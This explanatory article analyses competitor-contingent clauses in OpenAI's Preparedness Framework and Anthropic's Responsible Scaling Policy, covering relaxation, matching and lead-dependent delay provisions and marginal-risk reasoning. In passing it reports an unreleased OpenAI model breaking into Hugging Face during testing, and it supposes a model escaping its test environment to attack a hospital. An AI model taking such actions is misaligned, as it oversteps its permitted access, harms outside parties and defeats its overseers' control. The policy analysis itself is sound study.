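# Competitor-contingent clauses in frontier AI developers' safety commitments

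## What these clauses are and why developers write them

A competitor-contingent clause is a provision in an AI developer's safety commitment whose effect depends on what another developer does or can do. In one clause, a company reserves the right to lower its safeguards once a rival has released a dangerous system with weaker ones. In another, a company promises to delay a model for safety reasons, but only while it believes it is well ahead. The main examples come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

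Both are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training such a model takes so much computing power that only a handful of companies compete. Their models write software, assist with research and operate computers. At a high enough skill level, these abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and a model that works for long stretches without supervision could do damage without anyone asking it to. The clauses concern harms on this scale, not everyday faults such as wrong answers.

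### From capability thresholds to safeguards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets out which safeguards dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced its third version.

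The core of a framework is a rule that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain protections in place before going further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, aims to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three areas of ability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two capability thresholds in each, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention.

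When a model reaches the High capability level in biology, OpenAI requires security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse before the model is released. At the Critical level, the requirements begin during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

OpenAI's staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, uses the results to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group then reviews a separate report on the planned safeguards and how well they work, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

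Safeguards are measures that reduce the chance of severe harm from a model. Some apply to users, such as refusing dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse, and limiting access to people the developer trusts. Others protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also includes containing models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, during research.

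Crossing a safety threshold can delay a developer's work and increase the computing power it needs, as a recent case shows. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, as a precaution, OpenAI had paused work on Astra, stopped one kind of training for about two weeks, and put its largest training run on hold. It had also made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20% more computing power.

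### Why one developer's restraint may not be enough

A rival that skips such monitoring can put the same computing power into its next model. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from late November 2026, that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". It adds that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards.

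Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that catastrophic risk from AI depends on the actions of several developers. If one stops to build safeguards while the others continue with weak ones, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each has reason not to hold back alone. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

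The argument for these clauses rests on more than one claim, and a reader can accept some without accepting the rest. It seems hard to dispute that a developer that holds back falls behind its competitors, although accounts of how far behind come mostly from the developers themselves.

How much one developer's restraint achieves depends on the kind of harm. A person who wants help with a weapon will look for the model that refuses least, so one careful developer protects the public only as far as the others are careful too. A developer can do more on its own to prevent accidents inside its own systems. Constantin's report also covers an unreleased OpenAI model that, during testing, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Better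 monitoring might have stopped the intrusion regardless of what Anthropic or Google was doing.

Anthropic also assumes that the world is safer with a careful developer in the lead than with that same developer some way behind. This may be true, but a company has an obvious interest in believing it about itself. Williams and Freund think the collective action problem is real, but also point out that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic takes the risks seriously, and could have moved others to act. If so, a developer that stops alone may accomplish more than its market share suggests.

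A developer that accepts the argument can still promise strong safeguards unconditionally, but it then risks falling behind, or breaking its word when the promise becomes hard to keep. It can instead make the promise depend on what its rivals do. A conditional promise is meant to limit the developer's losses if its rivals are careless and to give careful rivals some assurance. Anthropic writes that such commitments may help avoid an inadvertent "race to the bottom" on safety, provided that other developers also invest in showing that they are safe.

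### Absolute, baseline and marginal risk

Promises that depend on what competitors do need a way to count risk when several parties contribute to it. Suppose two shops in a town sell fireworks. If both ask young customers for proof of age, no child gets hurt. If only the second shop stops asking, eight children a year burn their hands. If both stop, ten do, five with fireworks from each shop. The total rises by only two because most of the children who buy from the first shop would otherwise have gone to the second.

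The first shopkeeper's competitor has already stopped asking. The eight injuries that will happen whatever the shopkeeper does are the baseline risk. If he stops asking too, he adds two more, which are the marginal risk of his decision. The absolute risk from his shop is the five injuries that his own fireworks cause, including those that would have happened anyway.

The second shopkeeper can reach the same answer about the first by the same calculation. Each can truthfully say that he adds only two injuries, even though ten children are hurt each year and the two shops together could have prevented every case.

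For a frontier developer, the baseline risk is the risk of severe harm that exists whatever the developer does, including the risk from rivals' models, and the marginal risk is what its own decision adds. What a developer has to show depends on whether its policy measures absolute or marginal risk. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still used the absolute measure, committing not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The 2026 policy allows "marginal risk analysis", an argument that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks are unavoidable in the sense that Anthropic cannot prevent them through its own decisions. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risks, even where it thinks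 their marginal contribution is limited.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, along with the model's abilities, the harm they could lead to and the strength of the safeguards.

### The parts of a clause

Two clauses that sound alike can differ a good deal in what they allow. The differences lie in seven parts:

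- Trigger: the event or state of affairs that brings the clause into effect. It may be something that has happened, such as a rival's release of a dangerous model, or a forecast, such as a rival being close to building one.
- Standard of evidence: how sure the developer must be that the trigger has occurred. The wording runs from "rigorously confirm" to a developer's best judgement, and sometimes a text sets no standard at all.
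- Permitted response: what the developer may or must do next. A permission to lower safeguards leaves the developer free to keep them, whereas a duty to raise them does not leave it free to stand still.
- Floor: the level below which a relaxation clause does not allow safeguards to fall. A developer can fix the floor in advance as a list of measures, or define it by comparison with the rival, in which case it moves when the rival moves.
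- Disclosure: whether the developer must tell the public that it has used the clause, and how much of its evidence it must show.
- Who decides: the people who determine that the trigger has occurred and choose the response. They may be safety staff, the chief executive, the board or somebody outside the company.
- Switching off: what ends the clause's effect and restores the ordinary rule. Without such a provision, an exception that a developer made for one rival's conduct could outlast that conduct.

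### Four kinds of clause

The oldest text with a competitor-contingent clause is OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that Euronews (2026) dates to 2018. Its clause concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines there as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The other texts are the two companies' safety frameworks.

| Kind | What it does | Text | Date |
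|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation clause | Lets a developer lower its safeguards when a rival's are weaker | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| Matching clause | Obliges a developer to come up to a rival's stronger safeguards | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, since version 3.0 | 24 February 2026 |
| Lead-dependent delay | Promises delay for safety only while the developer believes it is well ahead | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, since version 3.0 | 24 February 2026 |
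| Stop-and-assist clause | Pledges to stop competing with, and start assisting, a value-aligned, safety-conscious project close to AGI | OpenAI, Charter | 2018 |

Relaxation clauses let a developer lower its safeguards in response to a rival's, and matching clauses have it raise them. Lead-dependent delay and the stop-and-assist clause depend first on how capable the rival is. A developer's promise to delay lapses when a competitor catches up, while the pledge in OpenAI's Charter takes effect when another project is close to building AGI first, and only if that project is responsible. A single document can contain several kinds of clause, and a developer can replace one kind with another. Williams and Freund point out, for example, that Anthropic's earlier policies contained a relaxation clause in a footnote.

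All of these clauses began as voluntary promises that the developer could amend. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework" and revised it eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the policy's third version, notes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic could always revise its commitments. He adds that Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adhere to anything similar.

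OpenAI has kept the same freedom. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls the framework "a living document", and in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. The company's Charter contains no procedure for amendment. Altman (2026) set out the company's outlook afresh in *Our principles* in April 2026 and did not mention stepping aside for another project, as Euronews reported.

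According to Williams and Freund, the frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Developers have responded by writing separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose in May 2026, and says that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

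## OpenAI's provision for lowering safeguards when a rival does

OpenAI's relaxation clause is section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework, version 2, of 15 April 2025. The section has the title "Marginal risk" and is only a paragraph and three bullet points long. In it, OpenAI considers what it would do if another frontier developer built or released a model with High or Critical capability, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. Such a model could raise the baseline risk significantly and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the level of safeguards it requires, but only if:

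- it assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this claim.

OpenAI attaches a reason to the last condition, which is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

### The terms of section 4.3

The clause covers development as well as release, so a rival could trigger it by training a dangerous model and keeping it in-house behind poor security. The rival's model has to cross one of OpenAI's own thresholds, and OpenAI would judge whether it does. Judging a rival's model is harder than testing its own, because a competitor is unlikely to hand over a version that never refuses requests.

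OpenAI does not define "comparable". Its framework lists the security practices it requires for High models, such as multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, and staff on call around the clock. OpenAI could therefore compare security practices item by item, though outsiders can see very little of a company's security. For safeguards against misuse and against a model acting on its own, such as refusals and monitoring, OpenAI gives only examples and warns readers not to treat them as a checklist. Anyone with an account can still test a model's refusals.

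The clause allows OpenAI to adjust safeguards only in the capability area in question. If a rival releases a model with poor biology safeguards, the clause gives OpenAI no grounds to weaken its cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI may also choose to change nothing. The clause allows it to adjust "accordingly", which suggests that the response should be somewhat proportionate to the rival's conduct, but it sets no limit on the size of the change.

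At the Critical level, development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. Section 4.3 does not mention this halt, but lowering the standard would presumably let OpenAI meet it sooner and resume development earlier.

OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, so the minimum depends on how protective the rival's are. If the rival has almost no safeguards, almost any would meet this condition. OpenAI also has to compare itself only with the developer that triggered the clause, so it could drop below a more careful competitor and still satisfy the condition.

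The condition on overall risk is meant to prevent such a slide, but OpenAI gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase and makes the assessment itself. The two conditions also tend to weaken together. When a rival's dangerous model is available to anyone without restrictions, OpenAI needs the fewest safeguards to stay "more protective", and its own contribution to the risk looks smallest. In the fireworks example, the first shopkeeper could stay "more protective" by asking every tenth customer for proof of age, and could truthfully say that he had added fewer than two injuries to the eight.

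OpenAI would have to acknowledge an adjustment, but it sets no deadline for doing so and does not specify how much it would have to explain. It also does not say who would receive the information showing that its safeguards are stronger than the rival's. It might publish this information or give it only to a government.

The section has no clause restoring the old level of safeguards once the rival has improved. It can be read as requiring OpenAI to meet the floor either continuously or only on the day of the adjustment. Under the first reading, a rival that strengthens its protections also raises OpenAI's minimum, so OpenAI would return to roughly its original level once the rival reached that level. Under the second, the lower level could last indefinitely.

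### The announcement and the 2023 version

On the day it published the framework, OpenAI posted a shorter account of the clause that differs from section 4.3. In the post, OpenAI refers to a developer that "releases a high-risk system", which leaves out models that a rival has built but not released. OpenAI says it would confirm "that the risk landscape has actually changed", whereas section 4.3 requires it to confirm what the rival did. The post also does not limit the adjustment to one capability area, and it omits the promise to share information showing that OpenAI's safeguards are still stronger.

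Unlike Section 4.3, the post specifies an order of steps, which arguably makes it stricter in this respect. OpenAI writes that it "would first" confirm the change, acknowledge the adjustment and assess its effects, which implies that the public would hear about an adjustment before it took effect.

The clause was new in 2025. The framework's first version, a beta that OpenAI adopted in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), encouraged other companies to write similar policies but made no exception to its own rules if they didn't. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after mitigations was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. Staff were to determine the risk level by repeating the dangerous-capability tests with the model's safeguards in place, which left little room for a competitor's behaviour to affect the result.

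In version 2, OpenAI dropped this way of testing safeguards as flawed and removed the "low" and "medium" levels. It now asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI had good reasons for the change, since putting test questions to a model doesn't measure safeguards such as identity checks. But deciding whether a risk is small enough takes judgement, and other companies' conduct can influence a judgement more easily than it can a test score. In its change log, OpenAI describes the new material as clarifying its "focus on marginal risk", which understates how new it was.

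### A less visible route in section 4.2

OpenAI can also take its rivals into account without using section 4.3. Under section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group considers four things when it judges whether the safeguards for a particular deployment are sufficient, including the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. To estimate that risk, the group reviews other developers' models that have crossed the capability thresholds and "any public evidence" of their safeguards.

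OpenAI does not explain whether the baseline risk should lead to stronger or weaker safeguards. It could be a reason for stronger ones, for instance if criminals could use a rival's model to get round a protection in OpenAI's. But the reasoning in section 4.3 suggests that it will usually be a reason for weaker ones. If dangerous help is already available elsewhere, OpenAI's model adds less risk, and weaker safeguards may be enough to minimise that risk "sufficiently".

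A group that reasons like this has found that the planned safeguards meet the existing requirement. It has not lowered any requirement, so the conditions in section 4.3 do not apply.

| | Section 4.3 | Section 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What can change | The safeguards OpenAI requires in a whole capability area | The judgement on a single deployment |
| Rival's conduct | Developing or releasing a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Deploying a model that has crossed a threshold |
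| Standard of evidence | Rigorous confirmation | A review of deployments and any public evidence of safeguards |
| Floor | More protective than the rival, and no meaningful increase in overall risk | Only the general test that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Disclosure | Public acknowledgement, and information to validate the comparison | No specific duty |

The public may still learn something about a decision made under Section 4.2, because OpenAI promises elsewhere in the framework to publish its reasoning for major deployments and information about the safeguards for any model beyond the High threshold. An honest account of that reasoning would mention a rival's model if it had changed the decision. However, OpenAI may summarise or redact what it publishes, for example to protect intellectual property, and it has no duty to state what the group would have recommended if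 the rival's model did not exist. Readers could therefore be told that the safeguards were sufficient but not that OpenAI would have found the same safeguards insufficient a year earlier.

OpenAI's employees can learn somewhat more. The company documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and staff may ask for a summary of the group's recommendation on a model's capabilities and safeguards.

Section 4.2 is probably the more important of the two routes in practice, because the group has to go through it for every deployment the framework covers. Section 4.3 applies only after OpenAI has proved something about a competitor.

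### Fixed and moving baselines

OpenAI uses a different kind of baseline earlier, when it decides whether a model is dangerous. For biological and chemical weapons, it ties the High threshold to the tools available in 2021.

The fixed 2021 baseline can determine whether OpenAI has to treat a model as High. Suppose a rival releases a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and OpenAI then finishes a model with the same ability. OpenAI has to treat its model as High, no matter how many similar models are on the market, because it offers a novice much more than the tools of 2021 did. If the baseline were current tools instead, OpenAI could place the model below the threshold because it would offer a novice nothing new. Without a fixed date, developers could keep releasing slightly more dangerous models, each of which looked acceptable compared with the last.

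OpenAI also uses a fixed date for AI self-improvement, with thresholds that refer to the work of its researchers and the pace of progress in 2024. The beta had no such date for weapons. It rated a model's risk as low if the model was about as useful as "existing resources" such as textbooks and search engines, and those resources improve every year.

Version 2 therefore closed off one way for rivals' models to weaken OpenAI's rules and opened another. In the example, the fixed baseline means that OpenAI must class its new model as High, write a report on the safeguards and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group may then accept weaker safeguards than it would otherwise have asked for, because the rival's model is already in use.

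This difference between the two stages may be justified. Whether a model can help a novice make a weapon depends on the model, but how many attacks its safeguards will prevent also depends on what else an attacker can use. A group that ignored this could misjudge the benefit of a safeguard. The weakness is that no rule limits how far the moving baseline may shift the result.

### Who would decide

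Section 4.3 does not specify who would confirm a rival's conduct or approve an adjustment. Presumably OpenAI would follow the framework's usual procedure, in which the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the chair and members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms and can make decisions without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

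OpenAI can lower its safeguards without the agreement of anyone outside the company. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, but doesn't have to. The person who has the final say on whether a competitor's conduct justifies cheaper or less restrictive safeguards is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

Using the provision would also require someone to gather the evidence. In the beta, OpenAI assigned a Preparedness team to monitor risks and report on them monthly. The appendix on decision-making in version 2 does not mention this team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

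### Arguments over the clause

When the new framework came out, several experts commended OpenAI for releasing it voluntarily and pointed to its clearer risk categories and greater attention to emerging threats, while others had concerns (Fortune, 2025). Some of the criticism was about changes other than this provision. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, for example, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected OpenAI's reasons for no longer tracking the risk that models become dangerously persuasive.

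One objection to section 4.3 is that it makes the public's protection depend on the least careful developer. OpenAI requires these safeguards because it thinks a model could otherwise contribute to thousands of deaths. A rival's recklessness makes the world more dangerous, so removing protections in response seems perverse.

A defender of the clause can answer that it lets OpenAI remove only protections that no longer do much good. If a model that will explain how to make a weapon is freely available, refusals by OpenAI's model mainly inconvenience students and doctors. This is a fair answer, but it relies on OpenAI to judge correctly how much good its safeguards still do, and concluding that they do little would save it money and let it release models sooner.

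The answer also works much better for misuse, where people can switch to the model that refuses least, than for accidents inside OpenAI. If a rival's model escapes from its test environment and attacks a hospital, a similar attack by OpenAI's model still adds just as much damage. The theft of a model's weights lies in between, since a thief who can already download an equally capable model gains little from stealing OpenAI's.

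OpenAI counts all of these protections among its safeguards and security controls, and section 4.3 does not distinguish between them. If OpenAI applied the condition on overall risk properly, it would rarely be able to weaken its protections against a model acting on its own. A better clause would explicitly exclude those protections.

Supporters can also argue that the clause makes a likely event more transparent. OpenAI can amend its framework whenever it wants, and under enough competitive pressure it would probably lower its safeguards with or without section 4.3. The section at least commits OpenAI to announcing the change, comparing itself with the rival and assessing the risk. The announcement would also draw attention to the rival, which might then face pressure from customers or governments.

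However, section 4.2 lets OpenAI reach a similar result without the announcement. OpenAI could also amend section 4.3 before using it. The argument from transparency would be much stronger if OpenAI had the same duty, under either section, to disclose every use of a rival's conduct to justify weaker safeguards.

Finally, safeguards also burden people who mean no harm. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work, and that it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. It offered advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first. If attackers could get the same abilities from a rival without similar safeguards, these limits might leave defenders worse equipped than attackers.

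This seems to be the best case for some flexibility, although it does not require lowering safeguards for everyone. The framework already treats access for trusted users as a safeguard, and OpenAI plans to expand access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. If a rival is careless, OpenAI could speed up that expansion while keeping the restrictions on everyone else.

### Whether the clause is still in force

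Constantin and other journalists described the revision that OpenAI announced in August 2026 as a rewrite. OpenAI uses milder wording in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. It describes a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and promises to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. The post covers monitoring, alignment and security, but does not mention section 4.3 or how OpenAI would respond to a rival's weaker safeguards.

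OpenAI does not seem to have published a third version of the framework by the end of November 2026, so section 4.3 would still be in force. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. But when it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, it applied the criteria of version 2 and linked to the April 2025 announcement as the source of its rules.

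OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning continues. Ideally, OpenAI writes, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk like those required in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI is working on a framework to codify these practices, which may replace its current one. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's safety policy of 18 November, the company has kept to this approach even though it slows releases.

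Safety cases would shift attention to evidence about OpenAI's own models. They wouldn't necessarily remove a relaxation clause, since a developer could still point to rivals' models to argue that its own model adds little risk. It is not known whether OpenAI intends to keep such a clause.

OpenAI appears never to have invoked section 4.3. It would have had to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, and no such acknowledgement is known. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards with Astra. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by saying that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and did not cite any rival's model.

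However, "sufficiently minimize" is the test in section 4.2, and that test includes baseline risk. If OpenAI has kept its word, the absence of an announcement is good evidence that it has not used section 4.3. But OpenAI has no duty to announce anything under section 4.2, so the absence is not evidence about that section.

In November 2026, OpenAI complained of not knowing its rivals' standards and proposed shared rules that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. This lack of knowledge also casts doubt on whether OpenAI could meet the standard of evidence in section 4.3, because a company that doesn't know whether a rival's safeguards are comparable cannot rigorously confirm that they aren't. It can still review public evidence, which is all that section 4.2 requires.

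## Anthropic's commitments that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's relaxation clause is an exception to rules that otherwise hold whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's policy worked in much the same way until February 2026. Since then, the company has promised to delay a dangerous model only in certain competitive situations.

### The promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each level set security and release measures for its models. Anthropic committed to pausing work on more capable models, or delaying their release, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the relevant level's procedures. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to impose "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two.

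Anthropic measured a model's danger against a baseline that could move. For instance, a model could drop to a lower level if defences against biological weapons improved or if dangerous information became easier to find. But in a footnote, Anthropic said it would not count information made easier to find by other companies' language models, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". If another company's model posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline has a similar effect.

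By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described in more detail what a pause would involve. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If no interim measures were good enough, Anthropic would replace a released model with a less capable one, or delete the weights of a model it could not secure. It would also pause training on any model of equal or greater ability until its security met the standard. Anthropic thought it would rarely have to go this far.

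These earlier policies also had exceptions. Holden Karnofsky has pointed to their warnings that Anthropic might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, and Williams and Freund found a relaxation clause in a footnote. Anthropic could use an exception like this only if it could point to a careless rival, and otherwise the pause applied.

Version 2.2 also left a smaller way in which rivals' models could affect Anthropic's commitments. Before releasing a model under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to show that attackers were highly unlikely to get information that greatly increased their ability to do harm "relative to other available tools". This test did not exclude rivals' models from the comparison, although the 2023 footnote had excluded them from a similar one.

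### Why version 3.0 separates plans from recommendations

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy on 24 February 2026, citing the collective action problem. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), has two sets of measures for each capability threshold. The first is the company's own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever other developers do. The second is recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic considers necessary to keep catastrophic risk low but "cannot commit to following" on its own.

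For less capable models, Anthropic's own commitments are close to its recommendations for the industry. If a model could help someone with basic technical training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic will maintain at least its ASL-3 protections, which include programs that screen requests and answers. It expects these protections to satisfy its recommendation for the industry.

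The gap between Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans is wider for novel weapons. Anthropic recommends protections strong enough that even well-funded, well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to misuse a model or steal its weights. For its own part, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats.

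The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself is widest for AI that could automate AI research. It recommends that nobody, including the developer's own chief executive and attackers backed by the most powerful states, should be able to use such a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematically test its models' behaviour. It says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced by acting alone.

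Version 2.2 required at least security against theft by state-level attackers for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 recommends this kind of protection but no longer makes it a condition for going ahead. This is probably the most consequential change in the rewrite, because it removed the requirement most likely to have forced a long pause.

Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", narrows the gap between the two sets. In it, Anthropic promises to follow its recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, or if it is well ahead of them.

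### Which models are "highly capable"

Both promises of delay in Appendix A cover only "highly capable" models. Section 3.6 of version 3.0 defines these as models that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. The research must be in a field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons or AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research, and would consider a model highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

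This could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified progress and set out two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, that automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and that the trend could lead to further acceleration.

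Anthropic gives an example of the doubling. If developers normally gain a factor of three each year from more computing power and another factor of three from better algorithms, a normal year brings a ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

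In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) made the test stricter by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic observed before AI contributed significantly. Suppose other sources of progress dwindle, so that the field would move at only half its former top speed without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to its former top speed. This would satisfy April's doubling condition but not July's. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and in this example AI has only made up for a slowdown.

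The change could matter soon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* in The Straits Times. If METR's measure is comparable with Anthropic's, this speedup is close to the April doubling. The finding doesn't show whether progress is also twice as fast as in the best earlier period. The first way of meeting the threshold seems further off, since Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the end of November that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention.

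A model can be very dangerous without being highly capable in this sense. Neither promise of delay would apply to a model that could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen but was mediocre at AI research. Anthropic would still have to follow its own plan for such models.

### The three scenarios

Appendix A describes three situations and a commitment for each:

- Anthropic in the lead: Anthropic has developed a highly capable model or will imminently do so, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
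- Careful competitors: Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have a highly capable frontier model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk. It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and delay its own highly capable models until it does.
- General upleveling: Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard against one of its priority risks, and could adopt it at comparable or lower effort or cost. It will make a significant effort to reach the same standard, but won't necessarily delay anything.

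The first of these is a lead-dependent delay and the other two are matching clauses. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its best judgement. Deciding what could count as "clear" or "strong" evidence about a rival is also difficult.

The upleveling commitment applies to the widest range of cases, since it covers models of any ability and one careful competitor is enough to trigger it. It is also the weakest. For example, if a rival that designs its own chips could run a monitoring system for half of what Anthropic would pay, Anthropic would have no duty to copy it.

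### What "a significant lead" and "all competitors" do

The delay in the first scenario lasts no longer than the lead. Suppose Anthropic's closest competitor is nine months away from a highly capable model, while Anthropic needs a year to show that its own is safe. If Anthropic considers three months the smallest significant lead, its promise holds for six months, provided the competitor keeps to schedule. After that, Anthropic may continue with half of the safety work unfinished. Anthropic does not define "significant" or "soon", so nobody outside the company can calculate in advance how long the delay would last.

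The duty is also easier to end than to begin. It arises only if Anthropic has clear evidence of its lead, but it ends as soon as Anthropic no longer believes that the lead is significant. An unconfirmed rumour about a competitor's training run could therefore be enough to end the delay. A safer rule would have continued the delay until Anthropic had clear evidence that a competitor had caught up.

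If the only company to catch up has strong safeguards, the second scenario applies and Anthropic has to match those safeguards. If that company is careless, Anthropic's promise to delay lapses.

The word "all" makes the second scenario hard to satisfy. If even one competitor with a highly capable model is not careful, Anthropic does not have to match those that are, which also affects the other developers' incentives. If there were five such competitors and each independently had a 90% chance of having strong safeguards, all five would have them only 59% of the time. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them.

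Two features limit how much this condition weakens Anthropic's commitment. The condition covers only competitors who have a highly capable model or will soon develop one, so a careless company that is years behind does not count. When the condition fails, Anthropic does not have to delay until it has better safeguards, but the failure does not permit it to lower its existing ones.

### Where Anthropic promises no delay

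Whether Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model depends on two things, its lead and its rivals' safety:

| | All relevant rivals have strong safety measures | At least one does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | Delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or the lead ends | The same |
| Anthropic has no significant lead | Delay until it matches or exceeds its rivals' safety | No promise of delay |

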